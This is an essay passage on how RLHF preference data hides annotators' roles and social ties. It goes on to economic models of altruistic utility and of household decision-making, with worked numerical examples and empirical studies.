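OpenAI's researchers took the extension view in 2022, writing that they were aligning their InstructGPT models to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When hiring labellers, they used 75% agreement with their own answers as a soft cut-off. In a paper that year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. So developers do not always assume that whoever answers holds the preference. An InstructGPT labeller was closer to an agent in Strathern's sense, acting with the researchers in mind.

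Annotators may not know whose standards they are applying. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could have applied company policy, her own judgment or her community's standards, and he suspects that this confusion partly explains why annotators often disagree. The same annotator could also switch between these standards within an afternoon.

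### The employee and the eldest son

Suppose a man compares two replies to the question "My company wants to move me to another city. What should I tell them?" Reply A advises accepting and asking for more money. Reply B advises saying nothing until he has talked to his parents. He picks A 80% of the time when he answers as an employee and 20% of the time when he answers as an eldest son.

Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap in reward:

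r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P))

For the employee this is ln(0.8/0.2), or about +1.39, and for the son it is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If developers pool his answers without recording the role, the gap depends on how often he happened to answer in each:

| Share of answers given as an employee | How often he picks A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 75% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 60% | 56% | +0.24 |
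| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

If an annotator prefers reply A at the office and reply B elsewhere, and answers equally often in each setting, the reward model scores the two replies the same, although he is never indifferent between them. More data would not help, because a million of his answers would also split evenly. Developers could not tell him apart from a man who has no opinion and tosses a coin. If he did most of his annotating at the office, the model would score A higher, though nothing about him had changed.

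Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the answers to a majority vote before fitting the reward model, which loses even more information. If 56% of the answers favored A, the data would then record only that A won.

### Context missing from the data

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) called this problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and the poorer students miss information they need.

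They write the utility of a reply a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. This might be who the annotator is, what day it is or which instructions she received, so it could also be the role she is answering in. They prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats another. In the household with one sum of savings, the three options beat one another in a circle, each time by two rankings to one, so all three have the same Borda count. A reward model fitted to this family would score them equally, although nobody in the family is indifferent.

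A Borda count also ignores how much better one reply is than another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case where the option with the highest total utility loses for this reason. The same can happen to the man with two roles. Add reply C, which advises taking the job for one year with leave to visit home, and suppose he values the replies like this:

| | A (accept) | B (parents first) | C (one year) |
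|---|---|---|---|
| As an employee | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| As an eldest son | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose he answers as an employee twice as often as he answers as a son, and always picks the reply he values more. C has the highest average value, at 9 compared with 6.7 for A, and would nearly satisfy him in either role. But A gets the highest reward because it beats each of its rivals in two-thirds of his answers.

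Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a spread of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict between the two. In the man's case, developers could see from a wide spread that something was missing from their data, but not that it was his role.

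Later work has mostly looked for differences between people, although *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "situational factors" as a form of hidden context, alongside the type of annotator. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's reward function from a few comparisons, and it assumes that each type of person has one such function. If the man made his comparisons at work, such a system would learn his preferences as an employee and then use them to advise him as a son.

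*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the Borda result to show that a single reward model still correctly orders any pair on which all the hidden contexts agree. If the man would reject an insulting reply both as an employee and as a son, pooling his answers does no harm in that case.

### One person to a row

Researchers have built some datasets specifically to capture cultural differences. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. Each rating is linked to an anonymous ID and a profile that includes age, religion, ethnicity, marital status and country of birth. The researchers wanted to "expose hidden human context", and they accept that values are "relational and non-separable from the person,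 community or operating context". Even so, the dataset records marriage as a fact about the individual participant and includes nothing about the spouse.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", the instructions told annotators not to consider what "the company or others might value". An Indian annotator who thought her mother-in-law should answer a question about their household would have had to set that view aside or disobey the instructions.

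In an earlier survey for the same project, Zhang and colleagues did ask about individualism and collectivism, by writing replies that leaned one way or the other and asking each participant to choose. Even participants who favoured the collectivist reply had to choose it individually.

Strathern found an idea of self-ownership behind the charge of exploitation, and paying annotators for their opinions fits the same idea. On that view, an opinion begins inside a person and belongs to her, so she can sell it to a company and have nothing more to do with the buyer. PRISM paid annotators £9 an hour for their opinions, and Community Alignment paid them between $28 and $90. The resemblance does not prove that the companies hold a European theory of property, since they could have other reasons for working this way.

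One reason to collect preferences from individuals is convenience, since hiring one person is cheaper than assembling a family. Asking people separately also lets a wife disagree with her husband without doing so in front of him. The Community Alignment instruction is also useful because it discourages annotators from guessing what the company wants to hear. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Positive Alignment* that the mechanisms of preference learning do not technically favor any particular value system.

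By treating respondents separately, Zhang and colleagues also found variation that national averages would have hidden. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. On the two scales of values they analysed, responses varied widely within each country but little between countries. This is a good reason not to replace individual respondents with a typical Indian or a typical American.

The replies people choose between may matter more than who is asked. Zhang and colleagues defined traditional values to include parent-child ties and deference to authority. When language models wrote sets of four replies to everyday prompts in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards those values. Asking a model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. If no reply suggests talking to his parents, the man cannot show that he would prefer one that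 does.

A defender of the method could also add the role as an input. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) does something similar by including context in the reward function. The paper uses context to model differences between individuals, but the mathematics would work equally well with a label for "employee" or "eldest son". The reward model would then recover both gaps, +1.39 and −1.39.

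Someone still has to supply the label. At the Auhelawa funeral in 2004, the hosts and visitors disagreed about which kind of feast they were attending, so neither side could have labelled it for both. When the man's company wants an answer by Friday, he is both an employee and a son. Even with an accurate score for each role, an assistant would still need a way to choose which one to use.

The criticism that preference learning makes cultural assumptions is therefore weak when applied to the formula and stronger when applied to the instructions given to annotators. Developers could ask annotators what role they had in mind and stop telling them to ignore other people. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words and typically took part in 26 conversations each, so a researcher could start by checking whether the same person chooses differently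 when writing about work and about family.

### Standards in place of preferences

Some critics want developers to stop treating preferences as the target at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that matching an AI system to one person's reward function assumes preferences that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". The preferences of the man with two roles fail at least the third condition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow normative standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and accepted. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards for a good assistant. Asked about the move, it might set out what each choice would mean for the man's work and his parents, without first estimating how strongly he prefers A.

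This changes what developers need to find out, but they would still have to decide who negotiates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an agreement that respects "the individuality of persons", so they are not proposing to replace individuals with their clans or households. If heads of households did the negotiating, Lakshmi's father-in-law would have taken part without her.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes its standards from the law on trustees and others who have discretion over someone else's interests. It argues that developers owe users similar duties, beyond those in their contract. But it still treats the user as a single beneficiary and considers the man's parents only through him.

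Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a preference ranking does not show why someone holds it. A man's ranking of his career above his relationships looks the same whether it comes from "internal ambition or external social pressure". Defenders of preferences have suggested counting only those that survive correction for mistakes, or asking people which preferences they would like to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that both proposals depend on an outside judgment, such as what counts as a mistake.

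They are right about that, but to draw their own contrast between internal and external, they also have to judge where a person ends. An eldest son's wish to stay near his parents may be neither a private ambition nor pressure from outside. Still, giving up the distinction altogether would be a mistake. Sivakumar, for example, went back to Madras because his mother asked him to, and was miserable there.

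Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, write that "relational obligations are not preferences". They define a preference as something a user would choose if asked, and a relational obligation as something a system produces through its design, often without anyone choosing it. They have in mind companion chatbots such as Replika, which remembers past conversations and mirrors its users' emotions. Annotators who compare one pair of replies at a time cannot see an attachment that forms over months.

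That is a good objection to judging companion chatbots by single replies, but Pasandi and Pasandi do not discuss whether it applies to families. A son can owe his parents care while wanting to leave, so his obligation is different from his preference. But annotators can still judge which of two replies takes better account of that obligation, so comparisons can carry information about it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments shift a great deal when a close tie brings a duty of care, as when someone breaks a law for a parent rather than a stranger. Many language models' judgments shifted less, or inconsistently. These models may lack information about such duties that people could have given their developers.

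*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) moves furthest from the bounded individual. It defines a person as someone who takes part in a community, and models decisions as completing a familiar pattern rather than maximising a reward. On this account, people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office because different things are appropriate in each setting, so the man's two sets of answers need no special explanation.

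Leibo and colleagues also distinguish what is appropriate among strangers, which depends on widely shared patterns of approval and disapproval, from what is appropriate between relatives or friends, which depends on their own history. Two friends may take turns paying for dinner because they always have. This is a serious difficulty for RLHF, since an annotator on another continent may know the general rules but can't know what this man promised his father.

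Their theory helps less in deciding when a family's rules are bad. They accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can keep harmful behaviour going. In Lakshmi's household it was apparently appropriate for her father-in-law to control all the money.

### How a defender can reply

A defender of preferences could agree with most of this criticism. The man can consider his salary, his parents' health and what kind of son he wants to be, and arrive at one total preference. *Constructive Alignment* criticizes treating preferences as fixed, but it cites economic models in which utility depends on someone's identity or current state. Other models let one person's utility depend on another's. On this view, developers who average the answers he gives as an employee with those he gives as a son should instead have asked what he would want all things considered.

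The defender can add that somebody must choose the standards for a good assistant, and that a fair way to choose them would involve asking people which standards they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that judging a standard is different from reporting an overall preference, and that developers often confuse the two. That is true, but individual people are still giving the judgments.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks preferences cannot include ties to other people, but a weaker defence of the data developers now collect. An annotator who obeys an instruction to ignore what others value cannot report the total preference the defender relies on. The man may also not have formed a total preference yet. If he will decide in a conversation with his father, an answer he gives alone beforehand may be sincere and still poorly predict his decision.

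## Can ties to others be written into one person's utility function?

A defender of the individual preference-holder can point out that a utility function may depend on anything its holder cares about. For example, a son's utility can rise when his mother's cough clears up. Gary Becker and other economists modelled families this way. If this approach works, every tie between people can appear as a term in somebody's utility function, so there is no need for a new kind of preference-holder.

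### Two people who care about each other

The simplest version has two people and two equations:

U1 = x1 + a·U2

U2 = x2 + b·U1

U1 and U2 are the two people's overall utilities. The term x1 is the utility person 1 gets from her own food, rest and so on, leaving everyone else aside, and x2 is the same for person 2. The weight a is how much U1 rises when U2 rises by one unit, and b is the weight person 2 gives to person 1's utility.

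Each utility depends on the other, but substituting the second equation into the first gives U1 = x1 + a·x2 + ab·U1. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − ab gives:

U1 = (x1 + a·x2)/(1 − ab)

By the same steps, U2 = (x2 + b·x1)/(1 − ab).

Suppose a wife gets 10 from her own consumption and her husband gets 4 from his, and that a and b, the weights they put on each other's utility, are both 0.5. Then 1 − ab is 0.75, so her utility is 12/0.75 = 16 and his is 9/0.75 = 12. We can picture each reacting to how happy the other was a moment ago. They start at 10 and 4, move to 12 and 9, then to 14.5 and 10, and eventually settle at 16 and 12.

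These numbers do more than rank options, because *a* converts his utility into hers. Many economists doubt that anyone can compare two people's utilities. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, avoid part of this problem by making the comparison only within one person's preferences. The wife decides how much of her own comfort she would give up for her husband's, so nobody has to measure both from outside.

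Dividing by 1 − ab changes the size of her utility but not her ranking of the options, which depends only on x1 + a·x2. With a = 0.5, she will give up one unit of her own if he gains more than two. The couple can therefore love each other and still disagree about who gets the last of the savings. Simon and colleagues show that in their additive model, two people who want different things for themselves never have identical utility functions, however altruistic they are, unless one of them gives no weight to their own benefit.

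Two other decision analysts, Bell and Keeney, objected that this kind of model counts the wife's dinner twice, once because she enjoys it and again because her enjoyment pleases her husband, which then pleases her. They would add to what she gets for herself only a share of what he gets for himself, so that U1 = x1 + a·x2. That gives 12 and 9 instead of 16 and 12. Because every figure falls by a quarter, the change doesn't affect what either of them would choose, at least with two people and these equations.

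### Care without limit

The utilities grow very large as ab approaches 1. If a and b are both 0.9, the couple's utilities are about 72 and 68, and if both are 0.99, they are around 700. At a = b = 1 there is no solution, because her utility would have to be 10 higher than his while his was 4 higher than hers. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra 2020) discusses a similar example from the economist David Pearce, and another in which both weights are 2. In the couple's case, weights of 2 give utilities of −6 and −8, and extra food for either of them would make both worse off, even though both are assumed to enjoy food and love each other.

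A mother can still give her child's utility twice the weight of her own consumption if the child gives hers a weight of only 0.4, since ab is then 0.8. The model fails when complete devotion is mutual, and it fails at lower weights in larger families. If a wife, her husband and his mother each put a weight of 0.5 on both of the others, there is no solution, though the same weight works for the couple alone. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, worked out when such a system gives each person a single, well-behaved utility function, including in an endless family line. For a finite family with equations like these, it is enough that the weights each person puts on the others add up to less than 1.

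Some of this growth is only a matter of scale. Simon and colleagues make the weights in each equation add up to 1, so that someone who cares more about her husband also puts less weight on her own dinner. As the couple's weights on themselves shrink towards zero, both utilities approach 7, the average of 10 and 4. But when both weights reach zero, the equations require only that the two utilities be equal, so any number satisfies them. A couple choosing a restaurant has the same problem if each wants only to go where the other wants to go, so at least one of them must have some other preference.

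So the model needs an x1, a benefit that someone has before anyone takes her relationships into account. Strathern, who denied that the Melanesian person has a centre, would say that this brings back the bounded individual. An economist could answer that someone feels pain or hunger, whatever a person is made of. That seems right for pain and hunger, but it is less clear for prestige, which a Hagen man can get only from other people.

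The model also assumes that people know how happy the others are. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* jokes about this by giving its Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other, "abdominal hedonimeters" that can be read through their flimsy clothing. The assumption fits Hagen badly because people there regard one another's minds as hidden.

Ray and Vohra proved a surprising result about people whose happiness is linked in this way. Suppose that each person's payoff depends only on her own action and on other people's payoffs, that it varies smoothly enough with those payoffs, and that the equations linking everyone's payoffs always have one stable solution. If nobody can gain by changing only her own action, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This holds whether people love or hate one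 another. In games generally, by contrast, people often get stuck in outcomes that all of them would like to leave.

The result applies only when people care about how others are doing and not about what others do. It does not cover a wife who minds that her husband never cooks, even when dinner is good. Nor does it cover gifts, because a gift directly changes what the recipient has. In *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, Bergstrom (1970) observed that if two people both care about a third, a gift from one of them also benefits the other. A brother and sister who support their mother may each rely on the other to pay, so she gets less than both would like. Ray and Vohra do not claim that the situations their theorem covers are common, and such situations may be rare in families, because family life involves so many gifts and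 chores.

### Counting the person whom others love

Someone deciding what is best for the couple might add their utilities together:

U1 + U2 = ((1 + b)·x1 + (1 + a)·x2)/(1 − ab)

If they care about each other equally, x1 and x2 get the same weight. But if only the wife cares, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, the sum is x1 + 1.5·x2. Her husband's dinner counts 1.5 times as much as hers because she loves him and he doesn't love her. If ten relatives felt about him as she does, his dinner would count six times as much as the dinner of a man nobody loved.

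The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished "personal" preferences, about one's own goods and opportunities, from "external" preferences, about what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people's interests extra weight, and that contempt for a group can count against its members in the same way. The economist John Harsanyi also came to think that utilitarians should leave external preferences out. Leaving them out would restore the sum in the example to x1 + x2.

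Another argument for leaving concern for others out of the total does not depend on fairness. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, imagines Alice and Bob, who live together and could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study that Alice would pay $100 for and a lounge that Bob would pay $100 for. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have a room. These amounts add up to $300, but moving would leave both worse off if they split the extra rent. Alice would pay $125 for a study worth $100 to her, and so lose $25. Bob would lose $25 too, and since she cares about him, that makes the move even worse for her.

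The mistake was to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her regret at the rent he pays. Bergstrom instead asks what the apartment is worth to each of them personally, which gives $200 and the right answer. More generally, if people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves, any project whose personal benefits exceed its cost can be paid for in a way that leaves everybody better off.

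The converse does not hold. Suppose a mother's treatment costs $100 and is worth $80 to her, and her son values a dollar of hers 1.5 times as much as one of his own. By his own valuation, he gains $20 by paying for the treatment (−100 + 1.5 × 80), although it fails Bergstrom's test. But he would gain $50 by giving her the $100 instead. Bergstrom therefore considers a family that has already made every transfer of money that would benefit all its members. Under further technical conditions, one can then tell from personal benefits whether a small increase or decrease in spending on a shared good could help everyone.

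But the son may have a reason not to hand over the cash. He may care specifically about his mother's health and know that she would spend the money on her grandchildren. Bergstrom reports Michael Jones-Lee's finding that when people care specifically about others' safety, the right figure lies between the personal benefits and the full sum. *The Value of Human Life* uses this kind of concern to argue that government agencies should count what people would pay to protect others. The economist Michael Hanemann rejected the exclusion more broadly, arguing that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. The amounts can be large. In one survey Bergstrom cites, people in Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, though the payments were hypothetical.

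In the household with one sum of savings, the wife's first choice was her nephew's school fees and the husband's was his mother's treatment. Both are external preferences. If the couple thought only of themselves, both might choose the roof, and they could outvote the mother even if she asked for the clinic. The nephew would get nothing, since he has no vote. Dworkin and Harsanyi could fairly reply that the nephew's interests should count too, and that a utilitarian adds up benefits rather than votes. But somebody would have to estimate how much the mother needs treatment, and she says she needs it least. Her son's ranking may be the best evidence that she is wrong, but excluding external preferences removes that evidence.

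The remedy would also remove most of what some people live for. Lakshmi wanted to buy fruit for her children when they were ill. A sum of personal benefits would still include the children's interest in the fruit, but not her wish to be the one who looked after them. At the second Auhelawa feast, the remedy would exclude the children's wish to honour their dead father, and that wish was the only reason a normative individualist had to follow the pastor's instructions.

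### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, divided concern for others into sympathy and commitment. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he illustrates the difference with torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes someone sick, that is sympathy. If knowing this does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sympathy fits the equations well, since the parameter *a* measures how much one person's welfare depends on another's, but commitment does not, because someone who acts on it may choose what is worse for her.

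Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, then. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness and had expected politeness in return.

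An economist who sees only choices can easily mistake commitment for sympathy. Suppose that Sivakumar would get 10 from his own life in Hyderabad and 4 in Madras, while his mother would get 4 if he stayed away and 8 if he came home. Suppose also that she gives no weight to his happiness. Since he moved to Madras, the economist would infer that a, the weight he gives to her happiness, is at least 1.5. If a is 2, his utility is 20 in Madras and 18 in Hyderabad, so the economist would conclude that the move made him better off. But he was miserable in Madras, and may well have gone because he thought a son should.

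Commitment also occurs in ordinary cases. Bergstrom describes a study of why people would pay to restore wildlife populations. About 40% said they wanted to do their fair share. Others mentioned the pleasure of knowing that the animals would survive, or of having contributed to a good cause.

A defender could add a term to Sivakumar's utility for having done his duty. This would explain his choice, but only by changing what utility means. If U1 stands for whatever leads him to choose as he does, it may not measure how well his life is going, and there is much less reason to add it to his mother's utility when judging what is best for them both. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, credits Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, but thinks they still equated rationality with pursuing it. Someone can also follow a rule that serves none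 of her own goals, because she lives with other people who have goals too. An economist might reply that following the rule has become one of her goals, but this explains little because the same could be said of any rule she followed.

The equations capture concern, which is a large part of family life. Obligations are harder to capture because they come with a position and do not depend on how anyone feels. If a Hagen husband stops caring about his wife, his weight a falls to zero, but he still owes her pork for the pig he took. The weights a and b also do not record who gave something. In the 1981 moka, the same pigs could have gone to the same partners in the name of the young man and his father or in his younger brother's name, and everyone would have ended up with the same amount of pork. An economist could add a variable for whose gift it was, but would have to choose its value, and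 the mother and her elder son would have given different answers.

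## Can a household be modelled as one chooser?

Even if utility functions captured everything a wife, her husband and his mother feel for one another, the three would still share one pool of savings. Economists could predict how a family spends money by working out what each member wants and how they settle their differences. For a long time, most of them instead used a simpler unitary model, which treats the household as one consumer with one set of preferences.

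When this family votes on two options at a time, the school fees (F) beat the clinic (C), the clinic beats the roof (R), and the roof beats the school fees. A utility function for the household would need u(F) > u(C) > u(R) > u(F), which is impossible.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the family first votes between the clinic and the roof, the clinic wins but then loses to the school fees, the result the wife wants. If it first votes between the school fees and the clinic, the fees win but then lose to the roof, the result the mother wants. So when a household behaves like one consistent chooser, something other than majority rule must be settling its disagreements.

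### A shared formula or a generous head

In 1956, Paul Samuelson suggested that a household might act as one chooser because its members agree. A family of three could settle on a household welfare function, W(u1, u2, u3), which combines the members' utilities into one number and rises when any of them becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. If they always spend their money to maximize W, their purchases will be indistinguishable from those of a single customer with steady tastes. Samuelson assumed this agreement and did not explain how a family would reach it.

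Gary Becker relied instead on a head of the household who has money and cares about the others. His "rotten kid" theorem holds that, under such a head, even a selfish child will act in the interest of the whole family. Suppose a father has 100 and his son has 20, and the father always gives his son enough to leave them with equal amounts, in this case 60 each. The son sees a way to gain 10 at a cost of 30 to his father. If he takes it, the family's total falls to 100, his father again divides it equally, and the son ends up with 50. He is therefore better off not taking the 10, even if he cares nothing for his father.

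The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. First, the father has to be rich enough to keep giving. If he had 50 and his son had 60, he would give nothing, and the son could take the 10 and keep it. Second, the father has to act last, since a son who has already received his 40 can then do the damage. Third, the father has to be able to compensate his son for everything the son cares about. If an extra shift earned 20 but the son wanted 12 to make up for being tired, the family would gain 8 overall. But if the father divided only the money, the son would get 10, which is less than the 12 he wants, so he would turn down the shift.

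Lakshmi's father-in-law controlled the money, like the household head in Becker's model, but he was not generous with it. A household like his could spend as consistently as a family in complete agreement, because one set of preferences guides the spending in both cases. Evidence that a household behaves like one chooser therefore does not show that its members agree.

### What one chooser would buy

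The unitary model makes two predictions that economists can check against spending. One is income pooling, which means that spending depends on the household's total income and not on who receives it. If £10 of income shifts from the husband to the wife, the household should still buy the same things.

The other concerns prices, and economists call it Slutsky symmetry. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny a cup, and the household gets just enough extra money to make up for the rise. It switches a little from tea to coffee, and drinks three more cups of coffee a month. If the price of coffee had risen by a penny instead, with the same kind of compensation, a single consistent chooser would have drunk three more cups of tea. In general, the compensated effect of the price of good j on purchases of good i is

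s_ij = ∂q_i/∂p_j + q_j · ∂q_i/∂x,

where q is a quantity, p a price and x total spending. The first term is the ordinary effect of the price change, and the second adds the effect of the compensation. Symmetry means that s_ij = s_ji for every pair of goods.

A couple can break this rule even if each partner chooses consistently. If more expensive childcare weakens a wife's position at home, it may shift the whole budget towards her husband's tastes. A rise in the price of his tobacco need not produce a matching change in the other direction.

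### Adding up three people

In 1988, the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a collective model that makes no assumption about how a household reaches its decisions. Members have their own preferences, and the model requires only that the outcome be Pareto-efficient. Under fairly weak conditions, such a household acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

μ1·u1 + μ2·u2 + μ3·u3

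The μ's are the Pareto weights. Suppose the family gets these utilities from the three ways of spending its savings:

| | School fees (F) | Clinic (C) | Roof (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Husband | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mother | 6 | 3 | 10 |

If the wife's weight is 0.5 and the others have 0.25 each, the school fees score 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.5. Other weights produce other choices:

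| Weights (wife, husband, mother) | F | C | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 4.75 | School fees |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 | Clinic |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 | Roof |

A weighted sum gives each option one number, so the resulting ranking can't be circular. But any of the three options can win, depending on the weights, so efficiency alone does not predict what this family will do. It only rules out an option when another would be better for everyone. If the savings could also buy a television worth 5 to the wife, 4 to the husband and 2 to the mother, they would not buy it whatever their weights, since all three would be better off with the clinic.

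A Pareto weight measures a person's influence over the decision, and more influence need not make that person healthier. The mother ranks the clinic last, so the family repairs the roof when she has the most say, and she gets her treatment when her son has the most say. The weights also have meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities. Doubling all the mother's utilities and halving her weight would leave every choice the same.

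In the unitary model the weights are fixed, while in the collective model they can change with circumstances. If the wife starts earning and her weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the family may switch from the clinic to the school fees although nobody has changed their mind. An observer who treated the household as one person would conclude that its tastes had changed.

Economists use the term "distribution factor" for anything that affects the weights but not what people want or what the household can afford. Examples include divorce law, the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market, and which spouse receives a state benefit. Some bargaining models explain the weights by what each spouse would have after a divorce. Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak thought that staying married but no longer cooperating was often a more realistic threat than divorce.

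In *Collective and unitary models*, Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2004) show that the collective model can accommodate spouses who care about each other's welfare, since their concern only changes the weights. They also note that if the weights depended on something people choose, such as how much they earn, each spouse would work longer hours to gain influence. Both would be better off if they agreed to work less and keep the same weights, which contradicts the model's one assumption, that the outcome is efficient.

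### Working out who gets what

Suppose a couple spends 1,000 a month, and each thing they buy is used by only one of them. If the outcome is efficient, it is the same as if they had divided the money, say 600 for him and 400 for her, and then shopped separately. Economists call this division the sharing rule. Few couples do this with their whole budget, and it does not work directly for things they share. A roof shelters everyone in the house, so nobody can say how much of a repair bill was spent on each person.

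Surveys usually record what a household bought but not who used it. Clothing is an exception, because surveys list men's and women's clothes separately. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *Empirical issues for the collective model*, explain that spending on such a good can reveal how each spouse's share of household spending changes as incomes change, but not how large that share is. An economist might learn that an extra 100 of income for the wife raises her share by 30, but not whether it rose from 400 to 430 or from 200 to 230.

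With price data, economists can generally work out whether a policy makes each spouse better or worse off, provided that each spouse uses something the other does not and prices vary enough. They cannot do this for a household that behaves like one chooser, because its spending reveals only the combined function W, and many different pairs of individual utilities would produce the same W. The unitary model is simpler to estimate, but it omits the information needed to judge how each member is doing.

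When economists cannot observe how a household divides its resources, they often assume an equal split. According to *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025), making this assumption is still the usual way to measure how policies aimed at individuals affect their welfare.

### When mothers receive the money

In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit for mothers. The reform moved a substantial sum from husbands to wives without any couple having chosen it, so Lundberg, Pollak and Terence Wales used it as a natural experiment. In the national Family Expenditure Survey, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at about the time of the change. Couples without children, who did not get the benefit, showed no similar shift.

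This is good evidence against income pooling, though it depends on timing, and other things were changing in Britain in those years. The name "child benefit" might also have prompted parents to spend more on their children, whoever received the payment. But the name would not explain why more of the clothing budget went to their mothers.

Even so, Browning, Chiappori and Lechene warn that a failure of income pooling does not by itself refute the unitary model. If the weights depend on who receives the money but not on prices or total spending, the household's demand still satisfies Slutsky symmetry. The household acts like one consistent chooser whose tastes change with who receives the money, much as the annotator's answers changed when he thought as a son and not as an employee. They would call such a household unitary, though many other economists would not. The dispute is partly about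 terminology, but it makes evidence on how households respond to prices more valuable.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, used both kinds of evidence, drawn from surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected both symmetry and income pooling for couples, but could not reject symmetry for people living alone. If a faulty method or poor data had caused the rejection of symmetry, they would probably have rejected it for people living alone too. They then tested the collective model, which allows couples to depart from symmetry only in ways that a change in one Pareto weight could produce, and could not reject it.

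A Mexican programme called PROGRESA made a stronger test possible. It gave poor rural families cash if children attended school and mothers took young children to health centres and went to courses. The grants went to the mothers and averaged about 20% of household income. To evaluate the programme, the government chose 320 villages at random to start in June 1998 and made another 186 wait until late 1999.

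In *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers*, Attanasio and Lechene (2013) compared eligible families with no more than two adults in villages that had the grants and villages still waiting for them. By May 1999, spending excluding durable goods was about 16% higher in the villages with grants. Poor families normally spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they become better off, but the share was almost the same in both groups, at 79.5% with grants and 80.0% without. Something other than the extra money must have raised food spending, and Attanasio and Lechene argue that it was mothers' greater control over the budget.

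The test for efficiency needed a second distribution factor, which was the size and wealth of the wife's family in the village relative to her husband's. A wife with many relatives nearby may have more say at home. If the household is efficient, the grant and her relatives can affect what the household buys only through her Pareto weight. So if the grant shifts spending on meat twice as much as a larger family does, it must also shift spending on beans, fruit and everything else twice as much. Spending across five groups of food was consistent with this.

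Random assignment shows that the programme caused the difference between the villages, but not which part of it did. No village had the same grants paid to fathers, and the courses could have changed what mothers wanted to cook. Attanasio and Lechene took account of schooling and argue that tastes did not change, but they could not test this as directly as the effect of the whole programme. The result on efficiency is also easier to overstate than the result against the unitary model, because failing to reject a model is weaker than confirming it. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss point out that with only one distribution factor and no variation in prices, no pattern of household spending could contradict the collective model.

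### Manure on the husband's plot

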